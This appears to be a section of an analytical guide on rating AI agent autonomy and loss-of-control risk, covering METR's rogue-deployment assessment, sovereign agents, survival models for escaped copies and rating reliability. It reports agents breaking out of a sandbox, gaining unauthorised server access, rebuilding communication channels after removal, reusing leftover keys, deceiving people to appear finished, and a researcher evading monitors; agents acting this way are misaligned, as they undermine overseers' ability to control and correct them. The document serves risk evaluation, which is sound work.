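Agents have already taken computing power without permission. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the law firm Allens (2026) mentions an earlier incident in which ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted chips during training. In both cases the machines belonged to the company running the agent, which could take them back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also counts the access OpenAI's agents gained to Hugging Face's servers as unauthorised acquisition of resources. That is reasonable for a list of warning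 signs, but it is little evidence that agents can keep operating outside human control, because these agents took data and code and went on running at OpenAI.

Income matters because large models are expensive to run. Ball calls this expense the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to the technology, and thinks most other limits will have to come from people and institutions. Ball expects escaped agents to do online piecework and to bid its price down until it barely covers their computing costs. Crime might pay better than piecework. Ball is very unsure how many agents such an economy could support, and it could be hardly any.

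*Sovereign Agents* describes agents that already hold cryptographic keys, manage digital assets and make transactions without needing any one person's approval. This shows that an agent can have funds that no individual controls. But people set these agents up on purpose, so they are weak evidence that an agent could reach the same position by itself.

The July evidence on resistance to shutdown is mixed. According to the security company CovertSwarm, OpenAI removed the agents' messages and rebuilt the service they had been using, but agents built another channel within days. Their coordination survived, although OpenAI was still supplying the agents and the machines. Individual agents did less to preserve themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents that risked their own chance of success in experiments meant to help the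 group, including one that concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A test that checks only single agents for self-preservation could miss a group that persists as its members change.

### When a group of copies dies out

A simple model shows how an agent's skill and people's efforts combine. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate of b a month, while people find and shut down each copy at an average rate of d a month. Statisticians call this a *birth–death process*. If b is no higher than d, the copies are certain to die out eventually. If b is higher, the chance that a group starting with n copies survives indefinitely is

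1 − (d/b)^n

| New copies started for each one shut down (b/d) | Survival from 1 copy | Survival from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |

A single escaped copy will often fail even when conditions favour it, because people may happen to catch it before it spreads. They are much less likely to catch all of ten copies by chance. So one failed escape is weak evidence that the next will fail, and the best time to act is while there are few copies.

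A group of copies that is sure to die out can also last a long time. If there are on average one shutdown and 0.8 new copies per copy each month, the expected number of copies falls by about 18% a month and takes 23 months to drop from 100 to one. Such a group would reach level 5 of the illustrative ladder because it would outlast a serious attempt to stop it, but it wouldn't be permanent.

The model treats copies as independent, which favours the agents. If they all used one payment account or shared a recognisable habit, investigators could remove many at once. The shutdown rate might also be close to zero while nobody is looking, then rise sharply once a company or government makes the search a priority. Any claim about durability should therefore specify how hard people are assumed to be searching for the agents.

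### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether agents working inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents operates by itself without people's knowledge or agreement. It also assesses how much security and monitoring such a deployment could withstand. The idea comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which proposes sorting possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve one.

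Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR also received non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company what non-public information it could release, and then wrote the public report.

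METR assessed companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a product launch. The July attack supports that choice, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessment tied to public releases might not have covered that model.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. One of its benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code, and agents could complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which an agent would need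 to stay hidden from people looking for it.

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, outside artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour, to which it gave little weight. Robert Wiblin, who discussed the report for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, blames the deception and overstepping on training that rewards models for aggressively solving problems, or for convincing people that they have.

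An agent with that motive might take extra computing power to finish a job but would have little reason to keep running afterwards. This is less reassuring for longer jobs. Ball argues that any capable agent with a distant goal may find it rational to protect its computing power, money and copies, because losing them would make the goal harder to reach. An agent told to run a business for a year would have a reason to avoid shutdown that an agent fixing a software fault doesn't have.

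Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. Their monitoring had caught many cases of bad behaviour, but its quality varied, and someone could disable or fool it. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and got past the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

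That conclusion depends on the reasoning staying readable and the monitoring being switched on. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the internal model in July, so those agents had a better opportunity than the best available safeguards would have allowed.

METR concluded that agents in the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

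The Hugging Face attack fits the first part of this finding fairly well. Hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorised project, and OpenAI learned of its own role about a week after the breach. The attack does not fit METR's definition neatly, because OpenAI had launched the agents and given them permission to run, though not to do what they did. Nor does it test the second part of the finding, because no one at OpenAI was making a determined effort to end the attack while it was under way.

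### How far to trust the finding

METR designed the exercise as a pilot and acknowledges its limits. A company could leave at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it is.

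Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was cut without a note. Its desire to keep good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers cannot use the report to rate one developer's agents against another's.

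The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response and stands by its conclusions.

Most of these pressures tend to make the report milder. Despite them, the report included the worrying half of its finding, that small rogue deployments were plausible. The reassuring half deserves more caution, because any evidence that was left out or softened would more likely count against it.

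It also goes out of date faster than the other half. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, but when the report came out, a second round was only tentatively planned for late 2026. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, time horizons on software tasks would have grown about fivefold between the end of the assessment and early December. Stealth and strategic judgement may not have improved as quickly, but only a new assessment could establish that, so the March finding is no longer a safe basis for rating the newest agents.

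### Other places to draw the line

METR draws its line by what an agent could withstand, while Stix and colleagues separate bounded from strict loss of control by harm. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for severity, on scales they call arbitrary. A milder category, deviation, covers events below the damage threshold US agencies use to identify national-level events. People can still contain a bounded loss of control, perhaps with great effort and expense, but they can't contain a strict one.

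In this scheme, persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It is easily confused with durability, which is how hard it is to shut down the agent. An agent that helped start a pandemic could stop running within a day while the harm continued for years. Another agent could run indefinitely on a few forgotten servers and do almost nothing. The three degrees have no obvious place for the second agent, because it would be as permanent as strict loss of control but as mild as deviation. An evaluator therefore needs to rate harm and durability separately.

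Stix and colleagues also found that published definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act doesn't necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain control. A headline about "loss of control" could therefore refer to a brief incident or to a permanent change in the world.

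Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's systems. Writing in October, Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical but perhaps not far off. Calling all four "escape" hides the step from breaking out to full escape, which matters most for whether an AI can keep operating outside human control.

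Insider infiltration is a problem for any scale that ranks full escape highest. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) advises governments and contractors to treat AI models as possible insider threats when those models have access to classified information and other critical resources. An untrustworthy agent with such access wouldn't need to steal its weights or earn money. Its employer would pay for its computing and might keep it running for years because it was useful. The measure of who could end the operation would put this agent in the top row, because its operator alone could switch it off. Yet it might run for longer than an agent that had escaped.

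Ball makes a different distinction, between rogue and sovereign agents. A sovereign agent pays for its own computing and has no single location where a human can pull the plug. Ball takes the idea from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and colleagues, who list four traits:

- operational independence, or deciding for itself what to do
- resource autonomy, or finding and paying for what it needs
- distributed presence, or moving its weights and software between providers
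- adaptive capability, or changing its behaviour and tools as conditions change

The July agents were rogue but not sovereign. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, if it earned its money honestly and broke no laws. Ball thinks a complete ban would push such agents into crime, and would prefer permanent identifiers that would let others recognise agents with no human owner and shut the criminal ones out of the legitimate economy. Even a lawful agent is a risk if nobody can switch it off, because its behaviour might change.

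| Scheme | What puts an agent or event at the top | Where the Hugging Face attack falls |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Surviving a high-priority effort to shut it down | Arguably a small rogue deployment |
| Stix and colleagues | Permanent harm of the greatest severity | Deviation, on the damage known so far |
| Sourbut | No single top; full escape and infiltration are still hypothetical | Breaking in and breaking out |
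| Ball | Sovereign as well as rogue | Rogue only |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale | Below the top level |

None of the five scales puts the attack at its top level. Their ratings would differ much more for an agent that lasted for years and did little damage. Ball would call it sovereign, while Stix and colleagues would have trouble placing it.

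### Are sovereign agents already possible?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thinks sovereign agents may already be possible. Its report, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, shares its main title with the paper on decentralised AI. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises CNAS's argument as a shift of concern from agents that go rogue on a task to agents that never stop. According to Hermes' *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), the report's most quoted sentence is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Ball similarly thinks today's leading systems may already have the four traits.

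This is compatible with METR's finding because the two claims are about different situations. METR assessed agents inside four companies, where an agent would have to act against its developer's security from the start. But a person could deliberately release a sovereign agent, and Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to. Such a person could supply an open model, a server and some starting money, so the agent would only have to keep itself going.

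The first lasting agent may therefore need less skill than an escape from a well-guarded laboratory. An evaluator should record what people supplied at the start, because "it can support itself once someone has set it up" is a much weaker claim than "it can escape and then support itself". Even the weaker claim needs evidence from a full run. CNAS's forecast of "soon" is plausible given the pace of progress, but it would only justify preparing for level 5 on the illustrative ladder, not giving any present agent that rating.

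### The 2024 case for a lower priority

In November 2024, METR considered a similar danger it called *rogue replication*, in which agents outside human control earn money, acquire computing power and grow into a large population. It found no decisive barrier to this but gave it lower priority than other threats. Some of the arguments made that year for a lower priority have held up better than others.

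An agent that can survive on its own isn't necessarily powerful. It might earn enough to pay its bills yet be no more dangerous than a small-time criminal, and it would need far greater skills or resources to cause a catastrophe. That distinction is still sound, but those who drew it expected weak survivors to come first and give people time to react. Instead, dangerous skills seem to have come first. Models have broken into a hardened test network and a real company before any has been shown to support itself, so the first agent that can do so may well have dangerous skills already.

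Another argument was that people could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's AI chips, especially as sellers became more careful. This is still a good reason to doubt that such agents could match a large company's computing power, but a weaker reason to think they would die out, because a small group of agents needs only a few machines of a kind that ordinary customers routinely rent. The identity checks Ball proposes would help prevent such rentals, but Ball says nobody is close to building them.

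Developers could once mostly rule out lasting operation outside human control without testing for it directly, because a model too weak for general autonomous work was very unlikely to replicate and survive. This no longer works for the leading models, which now complete software tasks that take people a day or more. Evaluators now have to test stealth, recovery after losses and long-term planning directly, and these are harder to score than software tasks.

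The argument that has held up best is that a rogue agent is more dangerous inside an AI developer than outside it. Inside, it can reach the newest models and the best chips, and perhaps influence how its successors are trained, while an escaped agent has to find money to rent a server. METR's decision to study rogue deployments inside companies in 2026 is consistent with this argument. The comparison would change if developers slowed down, because a population of escaped agents that could improve itself even moderately would not have to slow down too. OpenAI has already paused some training over safety concerns.

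## Combining test results and evidence into one rating

An evaluator may have a success rate for every step on the path to harm, a record of one or two incidents and a judgement about durability. The evaluator needs a rule to combine these into one rating, and the same agent can be placed on different levels depending on which of the usual rules the evaluator chooses.

### Five rules and one invented agent

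Suppose escape requires four steps, and an agent succeeds at them in 90%, 80%, 70% and 10% of its tries. The pass mark is 50%, as in the server-rental example. An evaluator could average the four success rates, use only the lowest, multiply them to estimate the chance of completing all four steps, combine them into a composite index, or give experts all the evidence and ask for a rating.

| Rule | Result | Predicted level on the illustrative ladder |
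|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.5% | 3 |
| Weakest step | 10% | 2 |
| Product, one try at each step | 5% | 2 |
| Product, ten tries at each step | 65% | 3 |
| Composite index (geometric mean, equal weights) | 47% | 2 |
| Expert judgement | No fixed figure | 2 or 3 |

An agent that falls below the pass mark for the whole four-step chain gets level 2 here because a person could do the fourth step for it. The agent would then complete the other three steps in sequence 50.4% of the time, just enough to pass. All these levels are predictions until someone runs the steps in sequence, because testing the steps separately establishes only level 1.

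The average is the worst of these rules for a chain. An agent can't complete all four steps more often than it completes the hardest one, so its chance of completing all four steps in a single try is at most 10%, well below the average of 62.5%. An average is also easy to inflate. Adding six trivial steps that the agent always completes would raise it to 85% without bringing the agent any closer to escaping.

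The weakest-step rule gives that 10% limit without any assumption about how the steps affect one another. It also works when the evaluator has levels rather than percentages, because finding the lowest level requires only their order. However, it does not account for the number of steps. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 steps gets 90% under this rule, but if the steps are independent, it would complete the whole chain in about 12% of tries.

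Using the lowest score here is consistent with the earlier case for using the highest one on a safety scale, because the right choice depends on how the parts combine. The highest score matters if any one of twelve risks could cause harm by itself, and the lowest matters if harm requires every step. Real paths include both required steps and alternative ways of completing them. If an agent has two ways of getting a server, the evaluator should take the better one before looking for the weakest step. A willing accomplice is another such alternative, and could raise the invented agent's chance from 5% to about 50%.

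The product is useful because it shows where progress would matter most. Raising the fourth step's success rate from 10% to 50% would lift the chance of completing the chain from 5% to 25%, while perfecting the first step would lift it only to 5.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the true chance of completing the chain in a single try could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

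### Whether failures can be retried

With ten independent tries at each step, the agent is almost certain to pass the first three steps, and its pass@10 on the fourth is 65%. It therefore completes the chain about 65% of the time if it keeps its progress after each failure. If it had to restart from the beginning, it would complete the chain within ten tries only about 40% of the time. Extra tries would help even less if failures on the fourth step tended to be correlated across runs.

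The agent also needs its failures to have no consequences. Let p be its chance of success on each try and d the chance that people notice a failure and end the operation. Its chance of getting through a step within ten tries is then

S = p × (1 − r^10) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Multiplying S across the four steps gives the chance of completing the chain.

| Share of failures that end the operation | Chance of completing the chain |
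|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% |
| All | 5% |

The agent drops from level 3 to level 2 once people catch about 6% of its failures. An evaluator can't determine the right level from the four success rates alone, because it also depends on how often the people opposing the agent would catch its failures.

Noticing a failure doesn't help unless someone acts on it. According to OpenAI, on May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet from an environment meant to block access. By May 26, agents had succeeded, partly by using information other agents had posted. An internal team observed some of this around the same time, but in late June agents were still using the same service to communicate and gain further access. Anyone rating those agents should have assumed many tries and a d close to zero.

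Experts who judge all the evidence together can take such facts into account. In its Frontier Risk Report, for example, METR made its verdict on rogue deployments depend on how hard people tried to end them. This conditional verdict is more useful than a number alone. But outsiders can't recompute a judgement, so they can't tell whether the experts applied the same standard to each model. It would help if the experts chose a rule before seeing the results and explained any departure from it.

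### A composite index with gates

The most elaborate attempt at a formula comes from Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, named after a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. The Autonomous AI Scale runs from level 0, fixed automation, to level 4, full artificial general intelligence, with superintelligence as a further level 5. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes:

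- autonomy (how many actions it takes without interruption)
- generality
- planning
- memory
- use of tools
- self-revision
- coordination
- physical action
- accuracy of its beliefs about the world
- economic throughput

The index is a weighted geometric mean. With x for each score, w for its weight and W for the sum of the weights,

Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, physical action 0.5 and everything else 1. A geometric mean penalises uneven systems more than an ordinary average does, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. For the invented agent, it lowers the score from 62.5% to 47%. Chojecki also offers an optional penalty for unevenness, which multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score. This would lower the agent's score to 17%, still more than three times its chance of completing the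 chain on one try. The index is useful for comparing how balanced systems are, but it is not a probability.

The combined rating also depends on the baseline the evaluator chooses for each axis. An axis runs from a baseline, such as the performance of a well-tuned ordinary model, to a target, such as that of a team of experts. Suppose agent A has raw scores of 50% and 90% on two axes, agent B has 65% on both, and the rating is the geometric mean of the rescaled scores. If both baselines are 0%, A leads by 0.67 to 0.65. If the evaluator raises the baseline on the first axis to 40%, B leads by 0.52 to 0.39. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish the baselines and keep them fixed for a set period, which prevents unannounced changes but doesn't show that the original choice was right.

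Levels 0 and 1 both require a self-revision score of zero, so the zero rule gives every system at those levels an index of zero, whether it is a simple script or a capable agent. Chojecki's own made-up results don't follow the formula. One imaginary agent has a self-revision score of zero but an index of 0.40, which equals the ordinary average of its nine scores.

Chojecki assigns a system the highest level whose *gates* and audits it passes, rather than setting the level directly from the index. Gates are minimum conditions that a system must meet for each level. Two of the made-up systems are at level 2, with indexes of 0.47 and 0.59. The second doesn't reach level 3 because it passes only one of the nine level 3 thresholds that apply to it, although it misses some of the others by as little as 0.02. The gates work like a weakest-component rule with a separate pass mark for each component.

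Some gates test things an average would miss. To reach level 2, a system must keep at least 80% of its original index for seven days while the software around it changes, without human repairs. To reach level 3, it must find and install a new kind of tool and show that its improvement disappears when the tool is removed. Both gates are relevant to lasting operation, although the first doesn't test whether a system can cope with people trying to shut it down.

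The scale is poorly suited to rating danger because many of its axes aren't necessary for harm. An agent could spread copies of itself while being expensive to run and bad at estimating probabilities, yet either weakness could keep it from reaching level 3. A weakest-component rule is safe only if an agent needs every component to cause harm. Chojecki's scale was designed to measure progress towards general intelligence, which requires breadth. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests of real systems.

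### When risk comes from combinations

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, mostly avoid a single autonomy level and instead describe autonomy by at least five dimensions: how long the agent's tasks last, how many kinds of action it can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create other agents. They argue that risk comes from combinations of these dimensions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description, since they had very little delegated authority but worked for a long time and found a way into an open environment. If their ratings on each dimension had been averaged, their low authority would have partly offset their long tasks and open environment.

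In the paper's main example, five agents with narrow permissions run a data centre where a government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI workload to stop. From the starting state, no agent can restart the workload alone. But one agent can mark it as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and another can restart critical work, so together they can defeat the order without either exceeding its permissions. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, counting each single agent as a group, 10 can restart the workload.

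Sahoo and Shenk label their scenarios with levels, from A0 for an agent that only advises to A4 for one that can change how other agents receive authority. All five agents in the example are A3, so the average, lowest and highest levels are A3 for every group, whether or not the group can defeat the order. Even a single agent's rating can depend on what happened earlier. If the workload is already marked as critical and a copy exists, the agent that restarts critical work can defeat the order by itself.

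This is a strong argument against rating agents separately and then combining the ratings, but a weaker one against giving the whole group one number, because an evaluator could test the group as a single system. Sahoo and Shenk worked out their results by hand for an invented system whose agents follow fixed rules. They show that individually safe agents can be unsafe in combination, but not how often this happens in practice.

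### A rating record for the model behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report on the incident is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A short profile can keep the parts that matter most to a rating. The profile below describes the internal research model that powered most of the agents. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

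| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | Behaviour 4; ability at least 1, if getting out of the sandbox counts as a step |
| Evidence condition | Unsupervised for breaking into other organisations' systems; unobserved for copying its own weights |
| Durability | The operator alone could end it |
| Safeguards in place | A sandbox with restricted network access, which failed; the cyber safeguards, standard instructions and automatic review used in public products were all absent |
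| Date | Attack from July 8 to 13, 2026; OpenAI stopped running the model on July 25 |

Level 4 is the better rating for behaviour, though this is open to some dispute. The agents rebuilt their message board within days, even though OpenAI had revoked their credentials. That could count as surviving an attempt to stop them, which would mean level 5. But OpenAI had restarted the tests itself, and its measures were aimed at the service, not at ending the agents' runs.

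The level also partly reflects the agents' work as a group. METR thinks they together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A precise rating would include a field for what was rated, in this case hundreds of agents sharing information.

Durability also needs a note. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported that all work involving this family of models was shut down by July 23, but it then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. The delay seems to have come from an incomplete list of what was running, since the shutdown didn't depend on anything outside OpenAI.

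Stopping a model doesn't necessarily undo what it has done. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. This resembles the case in Sahoo and Shenk's example where an earlier event makes a single agent dangerous. A record that covers only one model can easily leave out such an event.

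If an evaluator published only "level 4", readers couldn't tell this model from the weak agent imagined earlier, which found an open connection and sent one message. They also wouldn't know that the safeguards of a public product were missing, or that it was still unclear whether the model could copy itself. They might assume that the model had passed level 3, which nobody has shown.

The missing date would matter more as time passed. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company was making this change after a series of incidents. A similar model trained now would face different restrictions. The rating of 4 would still be a correct record of what happened in July, but weaker evidence of what such a model could get away with today.

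### The case for one number

Even with a profile, someone still has to decide whether a test continues or a model goes on sale, and a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer. Developers with five fields to choose from will usually find one that looks reassuring, and a single level gives them less opportunity to do so. A single level is also quicker to use, which matters when the person deciding is on call and responding to an alert.

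But a yes-or-no decision doesn't require a full scale. Sahoo and Shenk's test measures only whether a group of agents can restart a workload that people have stopped. A developer could write similar rules that use the profile directly. One rule could be to suspend an agent after any unauthorised action on real systems, whatever the rest of its profile shows. Another could be to apply level 3 safeguards to any agent that lacks only one step, the safety margin suggested earlier. This rule would cover the invented agent whether its chance is 5% or 65%. The developer could then publish the decision with the profile. Chojecki's procedure similarly issues each level with a signed report that includes the scores on every axis, the logs and the margins of error.

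Suspending agents after any unauthorised action could have helped at OpenAI, where staff had seen such actions about six weeks before the attack began. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A rule based only on the level would have required the company to suspend the agents in May. The same rule would also stop some harmless tests, and a developer would have to accept this without knowing in advance which tests were harmless.

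## Checking whether a scale is reliable and valid

A rule that suspends an agent at level 4 works only if people agree on which agents are at level 4. They might disagree even about the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which another evaluator might have put at level 5. A scale is *reliable* if repeated ratings of the same agent agree, and *valid* if the ratings measure what the scale's author claims they do. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a dozen evaluators could all put an agent at level 1 because they had read the same faulty test result.

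### Whether two raters agree

The basic check is to give two raters the same file on each agent and have them choose levels independently. If the files differ, a disagreement could come from the evidence rather than the scale. Suppose two raters assess 20 agents and use only levels 1 to 3 of the illustrative ladder.

| | Rater B: level 1 | Rater B: level 2 | Rater B: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
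| Rater A: level 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Rater A: level 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Rater A: level 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 13 agents, or 65%, but some of that could be luck. If the raters had handed out the same numbers of each level at random, they would both have chosen level 1 for about 8 × 6 / 20 = 2.4 agents. The same calculation for every cell gives a table of what chance alone would produce. *Weighted kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, compares the two tables and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

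κ = 1 − (sum of w × observed count) / (sum of w × expected count)

Here w is the penalty for a cell, and it is zero wherever the raters agree. The simplest penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings. The ratings differ by one level for six agents and by two levels for one agent, for a total penalty of 8. By chance, we would expect them to differ by one level for 9.2 agents and by two levels for 4.2, for a total penalty of 17.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 8/17.6, or 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

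Many researchers square the number of levels instead, which gives totals of 10 and 26 and a kappa of 0.62. Under a popular set of labels from the 1970s, 0.55 is "moderate" agreement and 0.62 is "substantial", although the ratings are identical. Both penalties rely on distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. It is better to choose penalties before the ratings come in, and to base them on how a different rating would change what people do. If the only effect of a rating is that safeguards begin at level 3, the raters need to agree only on whether an agent reaches that level, and they do for 16 of the 20 agents. Chance would produce 58% agreement on that question, so kappa is 0.52.

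Percent agreement is most misleading when few agents are near the top of the scale, which is usual for a danger scale. Suppose both raters put the same 18 of 20 agents below level 3, and each picks a different one of the other two for level 3. They agree on 90% of the agents but on none that need safeguards, and kappa is slightly below zero.

A low kappa is useful mainly because the table of ratings used to calculate it shows which boundary between levels raters disagree about. For example, raters would probably disagree about the Fudan systems unless they used the same list of steps.

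### Anthropic, METR and a factor of two

Anthropic and METR spent much of 2026 assessing the pace of research at Anthropic, rather than the autonomy of one agent. In its August risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

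METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two assessors also almost agreed about the number, yet they differed on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

Better measurement might not have settled the question. METR's later estimate, for October, relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Brinsa reports that scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Careful assessors could therefore arrive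 at estimates above or below 2 without making a mistake.

They could also differ over what "twice as fast" is compared with. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was fairly slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but it soon announced that it had done so.

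Outsiders can't act as a third rater. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A third reading would be especially useful for evidence like this.

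The February report is an odder case because the two assessors gave the same rating. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model of its own, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but thought the report didn't support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the autonomy tests were saturated. Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR would probably have rejected the rating based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by its own tests and by the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

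A kappa table would count February as an agreement and August as a disagreement, even though the two organisations arguably disagreed more about the evidence in February. Raters should therefore record their reasons as well as the levels they assign.

The closest thing to two raters scoring the same evidence is an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Such a review can find flaws in an argument, but the reviewers read the first assessor's verdict before forming their own, so any agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people who rated separately.

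### Whether the levels form a ladder

Raters can agree perfectly about levels that are in the wrong order. Louis Guttman, a sociologist who studied attitude surveys in the 1940s, devised a way to test the order. If it is right, anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones, so the number of items passed shows which ones they were. Here are six imaginary agents and four abilities, with the abilities listed in the order that a scale's author expects them to appear.

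| Agent | Start a program on a server | Rent a server | Copy guarded weights | Keep a copy running for a week | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |
| E | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| F | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 3 |

Agents A to D fit the ladder. E passed two items, so it should have passed the two easiest, but it copied the weights and couldn't rent a server. An identity check could cause that, as it did for models on RepliBench. F kept a copy running for a week but couldn't get past the guards around the weights. Each of these two agents has two results that differ from the prediction, which makes four errors in 24 responses:

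Coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses = 1 − 4/24 = 0.83

The usual minimum is 0.90, so these abilities don't form a ladder. Some researchers count errors more leniently, as the fewest results they would have to change to make each agent fit. That gives one error each for E and F and a coefficient of 0.92, which passes. Anyone who reports the coefficient should say how they counted errors.

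Easy items also inflate the result, because an item that every agent passes can't produce an error. Three more such items would add 18 responses and no errors, raising the result from 0.83 to just over 0.90. A useful comparison is how often someone without the ladder would be right by guessing the more common result for each item. For these agents, that is 17 times in 24, or 71%, so the ladder adds rather little.

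When a scale fails the test, its levels become ambiguous. An evaluator who goes by the hardest item passed would put E at level 3, one who stops at the first failure would put it at level 1, and one who counts passes would put it at level 2. All three rules are sensible. The list of passes and failures summarizes an agent like E better than any of those levels.

Levels 1 to 3 of the illustrative ladder would do well on Guttman's test because their definitions guarantee the order. The test is informative only about abilities that could, in principle, appear in any order.

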